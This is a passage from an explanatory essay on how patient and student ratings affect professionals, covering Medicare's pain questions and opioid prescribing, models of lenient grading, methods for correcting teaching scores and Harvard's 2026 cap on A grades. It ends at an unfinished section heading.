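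The program first changed hospitals' payments in October 2012, but the early performance period ran from July 2011 to March 2012, according to The Incidental Economist's *Fueling my pay for performance skepticism*, a blog post about an early evaluation of the program. Hospitals therefore had a reason to raise their scores more than a year before their payments changed. Researchers who treat October 2012 as the start of the incentive could mistake part of the hospitals' response for an existing trend.

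That early evaluation compared hospitals inside and outside the program on eight measures of patient experience and twelve of clinical care, and found no clear improvement from the program. Irene Papanicolas and colleagues studied the results over a longer period and also found no evidence that the payments had meaningfully improved patient experience, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly*.

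Liu, Gauri and Jindal, by contrast, found that pain management was the only measure that improved in response to the payments, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021). They combined six sources of data, matched similar hospitals, and compared how the hospitals' scores changed. They warned that dropping pain management from the formula might make the program less effective.

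This is the result that should most worry critics of the pain questions. Hospitals can't easily make an old building quieter or get every nurse to communicate better, but they can give stronger drugs to patients in pain. If they were looking for an easy way to raise scores, we would expect to see it in how they treat pain.

However, pain scores could have improved without doctors prescribing more opioids. Staff may have asked about pain more often, brought medicine sooner or used other painkillers. The evidence that opioids raise these scores is weak. In Michigan, Lee and colleagues found that pain scores averaged 69.5 at the hospitals that prescribed the fewest opioids after surgery and 69.1 at those that prescribed the most, according to the managed care journal AJMC. If prescribing more barely affects the scores, it can't explain much of their improvement.

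A national comparison of Medicare patients found that new opioid use after a hospital stay was 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals in the 75th percentile for pain control than at those in the 25th, a relative increase of 6 percent. When KFF Health News reported on a study of this relationship in 2016, the researchers cautioned that the difference was small and could have other causes. A hospital that treats more people with broken bones, for example, may need to prescribe more opioids and may also be better at treating pain.

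The pattern also doesn't show whether the payments increased prescribing. Hospitals could have differed in both pain scores and opioid use long before the payments began. And if doctors wrongly believed that opioids raised scores, they might have prescribed more without improving their scores. Studies that measure only scores would not detect this harm.

If opioid prescribing fell after 2016, removing the pain questions from the payment formula would be only one of several possible reasons. In March 2016, more than a year before the questions stopped affecting payments, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids more cautiously. The guideline made no recommendations about surgical pain, but *Opioid prescribing practices at hospital discharge for surgical patients* (2022) examined trends among 37,009 patients before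 and after it was published. States such as Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey also restricted first opioid prescriptions, according to *Stewarding Recovery from the Opioid Crisis Through Health System Initiatives*.

So the payments could still have affected prescribing, particularly at hospitals that passed the pressure on to individual doctors. But the effect across the country is unlikely to have been large, because the sums were small and the overall effect on patient experience was weak. Opioid prescribing also had so many other causes that a modest change would be hard to notice.

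### Bonuses and star ratings

Medicare's payments went to hospitals, so they are a poor test of what doctors do when their own pay is at stake. *The Effects of Monetary Incentives on Physicians' Effort and Patient Satisfaction* provides a better test. It compared internal medicine and obstetrics, which were affected by a new pay policy, with dentistry and dermatology. Patient satisfaction rose in the affected departments after the policy began, apparently because doctors made more effort in areas such as communication.

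That is a more encouraging response than extra prescribing. But 84 percent of the 994 patients who answered came from the affected departments, so the comparison group was small. Average satisfaction was also above 95, which left little room for improvement. Doctors who are already friendly and thorough may find it harder to raise their scores by trying harder, so they may be more tempted to agree to an unnecessary drug.

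Doctors could also please patients by avoiding uncomfortable questions. *Do Payment Methods Incentivize Screening for Unhealthy Alcohol Use*, a 2025 paper on outpatient care, raises the possibility that doctors whose pay depends on satisfaction will avoid asking about drinking for fear of upsetting patients. It also considers whether such pay might instead encourage screening. Skipped questions would be much harder to detect than prescriptions, because nobody records them.

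In telemedicine, where patients' preference for antibiotics is strongest, ratings don't seem to determine how often doctors prescribe them. On the two platforms described earlier, an antibiotic prescription raised the odds of a five-star rating by a similar amount. Yet doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66 percent of visits on the first platform and in only 15 percent at Included Health, which trained its doctors to limit them. The diagnoses differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

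This comparison can't show whether the ratings raised prescribing on either platform. To find out, a company would have to hide the ratings from some doctors at random, or offer only some doctors a bonus for high ratings, and then compare what the two groups prescribed. Telemedicine companies already have all the records they would need, so the experiment would be fairly cheap.

Hospitals have also cut opioid prescribing while still surveying patients. According to *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, the average opioid prescription fell by 56.5 percent after one institution changed how it managed pain following hip arthroscopy, a type of keyhole surgery. Patients' scores did not change significantly, and patients still rated their pain control at nearly 4.8 out of 5. However, only 25 patients had surgery under the new approach, so the study could easily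 have missed a modest drop in scores.

### How much did scores contribute to the opioid epidemic?

The epidemic was well under way before HCAHPS existed. Tefera and Lehrman pointed out to hospitals that prescription opioid sales, overdose deaths and admissions for treatment had all been rising since at least 1999, and that deaths rose fastest in the early 2000s. Patients first answered the HCAHPS survey in 2006. Opioid prescriptions peaked in the early 2010s, around the time the scores began to affect payments. If tying payments to scores had been a major cause, prescribing should have risen faster afterward.

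CMS had an obvious interest in defending its own survey, but its point about timing is good. The timing rules out HCAHPS as the cause of the original surge in prescribing, and makes it unlikely that the payments did much to sustain it. Earlier patient surveys may still have contributed, because private companies were selling them before HCAHPS and employers may have used them to judge doctors. Prescribing might also have fallen sooner without the payments.

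Drug marketing fits the timing better. Tefera and Lehrman link the rise in prescriptions to companies that promoted opioids to patients and doctors, including for patients who would not traditionally have received them. Direct evidence also connects marketing with heavier prescribing. *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume* compared 8,669 doctors who received an opioid-related payment in 2015, but not in the previous two years, with 153,723 others.

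Among the doctors who received payments, average prescribing rose from 10,624 daily opioid doses a year to 10,906. Among the others, it fell from 9,941 to 9,666. These changes differ by 557 daily doses, or about 5 percent of what the paid doctors had prescribed before. Companies may have chosen doctors who were about to prescribe more anyway, so the payments may not have caused all of that difference. But researchers measured actual prescriptions here, which they have rarely done for patient satisfaction scores.

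The campaign to take pain more seriously also came first. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for managing pain, partly because many patients were getting too little treatment for it. Pain became known as the "fifth vital sign", alongside blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. The standards also reflected a mistaken view of how addictive opioids were, according to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*.

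Nurses check vital signs routinely, and doctors try to bring abnormal ones back to normal. This works for blood pressure because a machine can measure it. For pain, nurses have to rely on what patients tell them, and a patient can be in a lot of pain while recovering well. If a hospital treats every high pain rating as a problem that staff must fix, doctors will probably give more drugs even if patients never fill in a satisfaction survey.

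The effects of this campaign are hard to separate from those of the HCAHPS questions, because both encouraged hospitals to monitor and reduce pain. The clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* blamed both. One said staff focused on patient satisfaction while also recording pain on a scale, as though it were a vital sign. Satisfaction scores may have kept up the pressure for more pain treatment after the campaign had changed what doctors considered normal.

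Medicare's other payment rules don't seem to have been a strong reason to choose opioids. MedPAC (2019), a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found no clear sign that hospital payment rules discouraged other painkillers, and thought other considerations, including patients' experience of their care, might matter more. Satisfaction scores could therefore have had some effect, but these findings don't measure it.

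The drugs that killed people also changed. Heroin deaths began to rise sharply around 2011, followed after 2012 by deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. Hospital surveys could have contributed to these deaths only indirectly, for instance if someone became addicted after an operation and later turned to illegal drugs. This presumably happened to some patients, but nobody knows how many were first prescribed opioids because a doctor was worried about a score.

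Kolodny, one of the strongest critics of the pain questions, told KFF Health News that they were "a contributing factor" rather than a cause of the opioid epidemic. Even that may overstate their role, since the evidence comes mostly from doctors' own reports. Drug marketing and the campaign against untreated pain almost certainly contributed more, because they started earlier and reached doctors whom Medicare's hospital payments did not affect.

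The belief that the payments were powerful has persisted since the pain questions were dropped. *Novel objective-subjective pain assessment score results in decreased opioid prescription*, a 2026 study of spine surgery, still states that pain control and patient satisfaction heavily influenced surgeons' pay. That may have been true at hospitals that tied surgeons' pay to patient ratings, but Medicare's formula never put more than a tiny share of a hospital's income at risk based on pain scores.

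## Why do some professionals yield to a score and others resist?

Professionals respond differently mostly because a score matters more to some than to others, and because they differ in how much they mind doing a job badly. A lecturer whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to grade leniently that a tenured professor lacks, yet some lecturers on short contracts still grade strictly. Economists' models of this choice help to work out which changes in a job would make yielding more or less likely, but they can't show how many people yield.

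### Several duties, one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured duty makes people work harder but draws their attention away from their other duties. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave pupils answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

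In the simplest version of the model, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever duty it is spent on, so the worker spends it wherever it pays most. Even a small bonus for basic skills then takes all the paid effort away from creative thinking. If the school can't do without creative thinking, its best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus. A fixed salary works here only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will divide that much effort as the employer asks.

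Real duties don't always compete like this. If doing one makes another easier, rewarding the first helps both. A lecturer who organizes a course better to please students will probably teach them more too, but one who drops the hardest topic probably won't. So whether a teaching score does harm depends a lot on the easiest way to raise it.

Employers can also use rules where rewards would backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why bureaucracies have so many rules. For example, an office that can't measure its employees' work well may ban personal phone calls. A limit on the number of As is a similar rule. It blocks an easy way for teachers to raise their scores, and no one has to measure learning to enforce it.

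### Two ways to raise a rating

*Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives* (Love and Kotchen, 2010) models a professor who cares about ratings, research and how much students study. Better preparation raises the professor's ratings but takes time from research. Lenient grading also raises ratings and takes no time, but students respond by studying less.

An earlier draft, Kotchen and Love (2004), includes a simple example. The professor puts weight *α* on ratings, *β* on research and 1 on students' study time. The average grade, preparation and study time all run from 0 to 1, and the professor's best choice gives

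$$\text{grade} = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+1}, \quad \text{preparation} = \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}, \quad \text{study time} = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The table shows what happens when a college doubles one of the weights.

| Weight on ratings | Weight on research | Average grade | Preparation | Study time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
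| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In Kotchen and Love's model, when a college puts more weight on ratings, professors prepare their classes better but also give higher grades, and students study less. If the college instead puts more weight on research, grades rise just as much, because professors prepare less and grade leniently to make up for it. In the general version of the model, putting more weight on ratings can even reduce preparation, though Kotchen and Love call this an extreme case.

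With a binding limit on the average grade, the professor can raise ratings only by preparing better. A college can then put more weight on ratings without making students study less.

The evidence for the model is thin. Kotchen and Love point out that average grades in the late 1990s were higher at elite universities, such as Brown (3.47), than at less selective ones, such as Auburn (2.76). They think elite universities demand more from professors in teaching and research combined. But elite universities also admit stronger students, which could explain the higher grades.

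### Morrill's model of a lenient grader

Morrill's 2026 model leaves out research and looks more closely at grading. A teacher chooses *g*, the share of students who get an A. The right share is one half, and every teacher knows this. Three things affect the choice:

- **Conscientiousness (*m*).** The teacher dislikes departing from the right share, and large departures are disproportionately unpleasant.
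- **Grading effort (*t*).** Grading is hardest when half the class gets an A, because it then requires the most judgment calls. Giving nearly everyone an A, or nearly no one, saves work.
- **The pull of ratings and enrollment (*b*).** Easy grading raises ratings and attracts students. The pull is positive for a teacher who needs good ratings, but can be negative for one who ignores them and wants a smaller class.

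The teacher chooses *g* to maximize

$$-\frac{m}{2}\left(g-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + bg - tg(1-g)$$

At the best choice, a slightly more lenient standard would gain the teacher exactly as much as it costs. The gain is *b* and the cost is (*m* − 2*t*)(*g* − ½), so

$$g = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{m-2t}$$

Suppose that *m* is 2 and *t* is 0.25, which makes the denominator 1.5. A teacher with a strong pull, *b* = 0.3, gives As to 70 percent of the class, while one with a weak pull, *b* = 0.03, gives them to 52 percent. The first teacher is ten times as far from the right share as the second but does a hundred times the harm, because Morrill assumes that the harm to students grows with the square of the distance. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured *m*, *t* or *b* for real teachers.

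Grading effort can greatly affect how many As a teacher gives. If *t* rises to 0.75, perhaps because the teacher has lost an assistant, the denominator falls to 0.5. The teacher with the weak pull now gives 56 percent As, and the one with the strong pull gives everyone an A. A very lenient grader may therefore be overworked or careless rather than desperate for good ratings.

In spring 2025, one instructor of introductory microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave As to 17 percent of students, while another gave them to 80 percent. It's hard to believe that their students differed that much. The gap fits the model but isn't a test of it, because Morrill has no data on what the instructors cared about. They may just have disagreed about what deserves an A.

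### When teachers misjudge what raises their scores

Real teachers may not know how much lenient grading helps their ratings, as the teachers in Morrill's model do. The following example, which is not from Morrill's paper, ignores enrollment and takes *b* to be the value a teacher puts on a rating point, multiplied by the number of points the teacher expects to gain from easier grading. A teacher who thinks the effect is three times its true size then has a *b* three times as large as they would if they knew the true effect, and moves three times as far from the right share.

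With the same *m* and *t* as before, suppose a teacher with accurate beliefs has a *b* of 0.1 and gives 57 percent As, while a colleague identical except for the exaggerated belief gives 70 percent. Correcting the colleague's belief would have the same effect as making ratings matter a third as much to the colleague. If a behavior has no effect on ratings, as Harvard's analysis suggested for workload, the whole response comes from the mistaken belief that it does.

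### Job security and professional norms

Most factors that limit or strengthen the pressure change a quantity in Morrill's model. Job security lowers *b*, because a bad rating does less harm to a secure teacher. That fits the evidence that untenured teachers grade more leniently, but tenure shouldn't change every teacher's grading. In an extension of their model, Kotchen and Love assume that professors follow either their own preferences or the college's demands, whichever are stronger. A professor who graded easily only to keep the job may become stricter after tenure, while one who personally cares a lot about good ratings will keep grading the same way.

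Professional norms raise *m*. Doctors seem to have more of this restraint than most people, though they vary a lot. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* (2022), Li, Casalino and colleagues found that doctors were twice as likely to be altruistic as the comparison groups. In *Physician Altruism and Spending, Hospital Admissions, and Emergency Department Visits* (2024), Casalino, Kariv and colleagues had 250 doctors divide real money between themselves and a stranger 25 times, and classed 45 of them as altruistic. After adjusting for differences between doctors, practices and patients, they found that the altruistic doctors' patients had 38 percent fewer preventable hospital admissions and 9 percent lower spending than the other doctors' patients.

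These results are fragile. Before adjustment, the altruistic doctors' patients had slightly higher spending, and the effects were no longer statistically significant under a looser definition of altruism. Neither study examined patient satisfaction scores. A kind doctor might even find it harder to refuse an upset patient, so the norm that helps is probably concern for the patient's health rather than kindness in general.

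### Fear of harm and liability

Professionals probably also resist more when yielding could do serious harm that others can trace to them. A teacher who gives an undeserved A will probably never meet anyone it hurt. A doctor who prescribes an opioid may learn that the patient died of an overdose, and the doctor's name is on the prescription. Prescribing unnecessary antibiotics is an intermediate case, since much of the harm from resistant bacteria falls on strangers.

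Liability doesn't always help doctors resist, though. A doctor who worries about a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis has another reason to order the scan a patient wants. Fear of being sued probably discourages dangerous prescriptions more than unnecessary tests.

An employer can also create a penalty that counters the pressure to please. In interviews for *Evaluation of prescription review and feedback policy on rational antibiotic use*, a study of clinics in Beijing, one administrator said doctors compromise with patients to avoid complaints. But prescription reviews also affected the doctors' pay. Some doctors became more careful as a result, while others resented the reviews.

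### Who is watching

*The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* (Cheo, Ge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether doctors prescribe less when they expect someone to check. The researchers sent students posing as patients with mild colds to private clinics in Jinan, China, where doctors earn money from the drugs they sell. Three weeks before the second round of visits, the researchers told a random half of the clinics that an anonymous patient would assess their care.

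In the clinics that got the warning, 89 percent of doctors prescribed at least one drug, compared with 100 percent in the other clinics. But they didn't prescribe fewer antibiotics, perhaps because they didn't think an antibiotic would look bad. The antibiotic figures were 68 percent with the warning and 57 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The small overall effect makes sense if prescribing is a yes-or-no decision. In Cheo and colleagues' model, a doctor weighs the profit from a drug against the patient's interests and the embarrassment an inspection might bring. The prospect of an inspection changes the decision only for doctors already close to refusing. A teacher, by contrast, can respond to slightly more pressure by giving slightly more As.

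Doctors also sometimes respond to comparisons with their colleagues. In the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, such comparisons improved prescribing in four of seven randomized studies. Making the feedback personal seems to help. In the randomized trial *Improving antibiotic prescribing for pediatric acute respiratory tract infections*, feedback to individual clinicians worked better than feedback to whole clinics.

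A small trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that peer comparison had no significant effect on prescribing for illnesses that don't need antibiotics. All the clinicians had first completed training, and prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across the whole trial, which left little room for peer comparison to reduce it further.

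Visibility can also make strict people more lenient. Morrill writes that when Occidental College gave instructors reports comparing their grades with their colleagues', grading became more generous in courses with low grades but no stricter in courses with high grades.

### A penalty for departing from the average

Morrill therefore proposes that department chairs penalize teachers for departing from the department's average, instead of just telling them about it. To do this, a chair needs to know only what share of As everyone is giving, not what share would be right.

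Suppose that half of a large department would give 70 percent As and the other half 52 percent, so the average is 61, and that a penalty growing with the square of the distance from the average moves each teacher halfway there. The two groups then give 65.5 and 56.5 percent. The average hasn't changed, and the stricter teachers, who were nearly right, have moved further from the right share of one half. But the harm from the lenient teachers falls by more than the harm from the stricter ones rises, so the total falls by about 30 percent.

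The penalty reduces differences between teachers, but it doesn't cure grade inflation. If the chair harshly punishes even tiny departures, teachers may settle on any common standard, including an A for everyone. Morrill proposes tolerating small differences.

The average grade can also shift toward the teachers who are hardest to move. In Morrill's example, half the teachers would give 80 percent As and feel strongly about it, while the other half would give 40 percent but don't care much. A severe penalty raises the average from 60 to about 76 percent and leaves students worse off than no penalty would.

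Morrill expects that showing grade records to students instead would make matters worse, because students would move to the easy sections and teachers would compete for students or try to drive them away. When Cornell put median grades online, students did move toward leniently graded courses, as Morrill expects, but researchers found no response from the teachers.

### How often feedback comes

People can learn what raises their scores only if they get enough feedback. Ancell and Wu describe a system in which students rate each course once, just before final exams. Suppose easier grading raises a teacher's score by 0.2 points, and the score also varies by about a quarter of a point from course to course for other reasons. The teacher would need to teach roughly a dozen courses with each grading standard before the difference could be distinguished from chance. That takes years, so most teachers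 have to rely on what they believe or what colleagues tell them.

A telemedicine doctor can learn much faster. On the platform with the 18-point gap in five-star ratings between an antibiotic and no prescription, about 40 visits of each kind would make the gap equally clear, and a busy doctor could have that many in one winter. Frequent feedback can therefore correct a doctor's mistaken belief about what patients reward, but it can also teach the doctor that prescribing raises ratings.

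### Biases that nobody can act on

Professionals aren't tempted to yield to some biases, because they can't change the traits that raters respond to. Ancell and Wu cite studies that link ratings to a teacher's gender, race, age and looks, although the findings on gender are mixed. In an experiment by MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt, a man and a woman each taught two sections of an online course, one under their own name and one under the other's. Students gave lower ratings when they thought the instructor was a woman, regardless of who was teaching.

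A bias like this is unfair, but it doesn't directly change how anyone teaches. In Morrill's model, it lowers a woman's rating by the same amount whatever grades she gives, so she gains no more from lenient grading than before. It could still affect her indirectly, because if it leaves her close to the cutoff for contract renewal, each extra point becomes more valuable and *b* rises.

### What the models leave out

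In all these models, people weigh what they would gain and lose by yielding. The models leave out the teacher who gradually makes a course easier without deciding to. Being conscientious does little to prevent this, because the teacher doesn't notice a conflict between raising the score and doing the job well.

Morrill's model also assumes a fixed set of teachers, so it can't show what happens when a college keeps the ones with the best scores. Kotchen and Love point out that selection can help too, if departments hire people who already care about teaching, but a hiring committee can't easily tell who really does.

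Morrill's model also doesn't explain why employers let ratings matter so much. Laura Langbein, whom Ancell and Wu quote, called the result a "socially destructive game". Administrators like high scores because they go with high grades, which keep students enrolled and paying. Teachers want better salaries and students want better grades, so no group has much reason to be the first to stop.

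## Can the ratings be corrected, or the pressure removed?

The ratings can be partly corrected, and the pressure partly removed. A university can adjust teaching scores for grades, but the usual adjustment can't separate the effect of lenient grading from that of good teaching. Limits on high grades bring grades down, but Princeton and Wellesley eventually dropped theirs, and Harvard's doesn't start until fall 2027. The best trial results come from medicine, where an employer can count a doctor's needless antibiotic prescriptions instead of relying on what patients think.

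### Adjusting scores for grades

Greenwald and Gillmore argued that if lenient grading inflates ratings, universities should subtract the inflation. The University of Washington does this with data from more than 25,000 classes. It predicts each class's score from three things: the class's size, how many students chose the course or took it for their major or minor, and how their expected grades compare with their grades elsewhere. Then it calculates

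$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{actual score} - (\text{predicted score} - \text{average score})$$

The university gives the example of a class of ten with a score of 4.55. The score drops by 0.10 because no one is taking the class just to meet a general requirement, and by 0.14 because small classes get better ratings. It rises by 0.11 because the students expect slightly lower relative grades than students in a typical class do. The adjusted score is 4.42. Some adjustments are larger. An algorithms course in the University of Washington's *Course Summary Report* (2020) rose from 4.5 to 4.8.

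But grades can also be high because the teaching is good. Suppose two classes both average 5.5 on the seven-point question about relative grades. One teacher is lenient, and the other explains the subject so well that students do better than usual. The adjustment lowers both teachers' ratings by about a third of a point compared with a class at 4.5. To justify that, the university has to assume that none of the link between grades and ratings comes from good teaching. It acknowledges that other researchers dispute this and that the adjusted scores won't be valid for every class, but it expects them to be more accurate overall.

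The adjustment could also be too small. At Utah State, the estimated effect of grades on ratings was much larger when based on a change in grading policy than when based on an ordinary comparison of grades and ratings. If that is typical, an adjustment based on ordinary comparisons would still leave lenient graders with an advantage.

It might be better to estimate the correction from a natural experiment such as a grade cap, which changes grades but presumably not teaching. The university would then subtract only what the grades themselves add to the score, and a good teacher would keep the rest. But the few such estimates each come from a single college and don't agree closely.

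Commercial forms have a similar problem. IDEA's *Adjusted Scores in Student Ratings of Instruction* (2022) describes adjustments for factors it treats as beyond the teacher's control, including students' motivation, preparation and work habits, course difficulty, and class size. But a good teacher can make students more motivated, and would then get less help from the adjustment.

### A correction that uses only the order of grades

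Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to know how strongly grades affect ratings. It applies whenever raters have just had a good or bad outcome, as when authors rate the reviewers who accepted or rejected their papers. For student *j* in course *i*, the model is

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \text{quality}_i + \text{bias}_{ij} + \text{noise}_{ij}$$

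The main assumption is that a student with a higher grade is biased at least as favorably as a student with a lower grade, even if they took different courses. A computer then looks for the qualities and biases that obey this rule and minimize

$$\sum(\text{rating}_{ij}-\text{quality}_i-\text{bias}_{ij})^2 + \lambda\sum \text{bias}_{ij}^2$$

The number *λ* controls how much the method attributes to bias. When *λ* is zero, the method attributes as much as it can to bias. When *λ* is very high, the method sets every bias to zero and returns the ordinary averages. Wang and colleagues choose *λ* by holding back some of the ratings and checking which value predicts them best.

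This invented example has three students in each course and sets *λ* to zero.

| Course | Grades | Ratings, in the same order | Average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | A, A, C | 5, 5, 3 | 4.33 | 4 |
| Strict | B, D, D | 5, 3, 3 | 3.67 | 4 |

The B student in the strict course and the A students in the lenient one all gave a 5. Since the A students should be at least as favorably biased, the lenient course can't be better than the strict one. Comparing the C student with the D students leads to the same conclusion. The corrected scores that satisfy this condition and are closest to the average ratings are 4 for both courses.

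The method needs a mix of grades within a course. If everyone in the lenient course had got an A and given a 5, while everyone in the strict course had got a B and given a 4, the method would not have changed the averages. A real difference in teaching would explain those ratings just as well as lenient grading.

The correction can also penalize good teachers. If the students in the first course earned their As because the teacher was excellent, the correction would be the same. The teacher gets credit only for ratings higher than those from students with similar or lower grades elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated and partly simulated data, which can't show whether the corrected scores identify teachers whose students learn more.

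### Correcting for who filled in the form

Some teachers get low scores because their students are hard to please. Ayllón and colleagues estimated how generous each student was, using 263,460 ratings that 15,862 students at the University of Girona gave between 2015 and 2022. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{rating}_{it} = \text{teacher}_t + \text{generosity of student } i \text{ toward teachers of } t\text{'s gender} + \text{noise}_{it}$$

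Ayllón and colleagues use a model that compares each student's ratings with those of classmates who had the same teachers. The model treats a student who consistently gives lower ratings as ungenerous, and one who does so mainly with female teachers as biased against women relative to other students. Each student supplied only about 17 ratings on average, so some apparent bias is due to chance. The researchers adjust for this before proposing a correction to the teachers' scores.

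Women whose students were in the least generous quarter were 70 percent more likely to end up in the bottom quarter of teaching scores. On average, though, women had more favorable students than random assignment would have given them. Female students tended to favor female teachers and took 48 percent of their classes from women, compared with 34 percent for male students. This varied by field, and in some fields women were at a disadvantage.

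The correction assumes that each student is about equally generous from one course to the next. A student who is harsh only when bored would make it less accurate. The university also has to link each student's forms over several years, which may worry students who were promised anonymity.

More importantly, this method can't remove a bias that all students share. If everyone gives an extra half point for easy grades, no student looks unusual, and the half point stays in the teacher's score. A prejudice against women that every student holds equally would also remain. So the correction makes comparisons fairer between teachers with different students, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to grade leniently.

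### Why earlier grade caps didn't last

A college can leave the ratings alone and limit lenient grading instead. In 2004 Princeton set a limit of 35 percent on A grades. It dropped the limit about ten years later after critics argued that it hurt students competing for jobs and graduate school places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At Harvard University, earning straight A's is about to get harder* (2026). Wellesley's faculty also lifted its grade cap, which had lowered both grades and ratings.

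With a cap on grades, no teacher looks harsh for being the only strict one. But if only one college has a cap, that college becomes the only strict one, and its students have lower grades than applicants from other colleges.

Gentler measures have done even less. Claybaugh recounts that Yale circulated data about grades, but grades stayed high. Cornell and Dartmouth printed courses' median grades on transcripts to encourage students to take harder courses, but only the most dedicated students did. Morrill proposes a penalty for departing from a department's average, which falls between publicity and a cap in strictness, but so far it exists only as a model.

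### Harvard's attempt

Harvard began with an appeal in October 2025, when Claybaugh asked teachers to compare their grades with those from around 2015, consider in-class exams, and explain to students what each grade means. The share of As dropped by about 7 percentage points that fall, more than Yale's experience would suggest, but teachers also knew that a committee was working on new rules.

Claybaugh assured teachers whose evaluation scores had fallen that the college reads the scores alongside median grades and courses' difficulty ratings (Bilger, 2026, *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation*). This is an informal version of the Washington adjustment. A sensible reviewer can allow for things that a formula can't, but lecturers have to trust that whoever decides on their next contract will be sensible.

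In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of As. From fall 2027, a teacher can give As to 20 percent of the undergraduates in a course plus four more, so a seminar of ten can have six As and a lecture of 150 can have 34. Supporters expect about a third of all grades to be As, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Teachers can avoid the cap by grading a course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The college will reassess the policy after three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*.

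The cap doesn't limit A-minuses. This is supposed to protect students' averages and so avoid Princeton's problem, but it also means teachers can easily please students by turning the surplus As into A-minuses and changing no other grades. Almost 85 percent of grades were already in the A range when the committee proposed the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Group Proposes Limits on A Grades*.

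Claybaugh has since urged teachers to treat the cap as an "absolute maximum" this fall, a year early, and those teaching several large introductory courses have agreed. Arts teachers are finding it harder. In theater, dance and media, 91 percent of undergraduates got an A last year. According to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026), one acting teacher now gives more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality, and worries about having to give the most creative student a B. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict something close to this, since the cap makes teachers justify their grades, and writing and attendance are easier to measure than creativity.

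Grades in philosophy show why many teachers wanted a cap anyway. The share of As rose from 30 percent in 2015–16 to 66 percent last year, according to *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026). Rinard's course will have a three-hour final and two written exams. Under the plan, everyone who does truly excellent work can still get at least an A-minus.

Nearly three-quarters of seniors who answered a survey opposed the grade cap, according to The Indian Express. The student editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects that the faculty has confused a common standard with a common distribution, and that a common distribution makes little sense in a course such as Mathematics 55, which only very well-prepared students take. I think this is the best objection to the cap, because a college can't tell from the grades alone whether a class with many As has a lenient teacher or unusually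 good students.

The cap may still lower teachers' ratings less than they fear, because a limit on nearly every course should upset students less than one strict teacher would.

Harvard's recent experience suggests that many teachers can ask for more work at the same time without annoying their students. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analyzed about 130,000 evaluations and found that students spent roughly 20 percent more time on coursework outside class in fall 2025 than in the same courses two years earlier. The share of written comments with a negative tone stayed at about one in ten. However, this finding covers comments rather than scores, and most of the increase in coursework time came in fall 2024, before the campaign against As.

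### Changing the questions or the judges

Grade caps don't change what teachers are rewarded for. Rao (2026) argues in *Harvard's grade cap won't restore academic standards* that universities should instead change how they judge teaching. Rao points to TEval, a project at universities including Colorado Boulder, Kansas and Massachusetts Amherst. It combines peer review, teaching portfolios, classroom observation and evidence of learning.

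Observation can improve teaching, at least in schools. Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, studied experienced teachers in Cincinnati who were observed in class four times over a year, mostly by other teachers trained to score them. Their pupils' math results were about 0.1 standard deviations higher afterwards, though reading results didn't improve. A professor who sits in on one of a colleague's lectures offers much less than this. An expert may also be a poor judge of whether beginners can follow a lecture, and may not want to criticize a colleague who will visit their own class next term.

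Some universities have also changed their forms to put more emphasis on students' own engagement and on the responsibility they share with the teacher, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Colleges Are Getting Smarter About Student Evaluations. Here’s How* (2019). Questions about specific conduct, such as how quickly a teacher returned work, should reduce the influence of a student's general impression, though the handwriting ratings at Washington suggest that some of that influence would remain. Medicare also reworded its questions about pain, then dropped them.

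Surveying students later, when they need the material and may finally appreciate a demanding teacher, would leave most teachers ranked about the same. Overall and Marsh (1980), in *Students' Evaluations of Instruction*, had students rate 100 courses at the end of term and again at least a year after graduating. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. Perhaps former students mainly remember whether they liked the course, and they still don't know how much they would have learned from someone else.

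### Telling doctors what they prescribe

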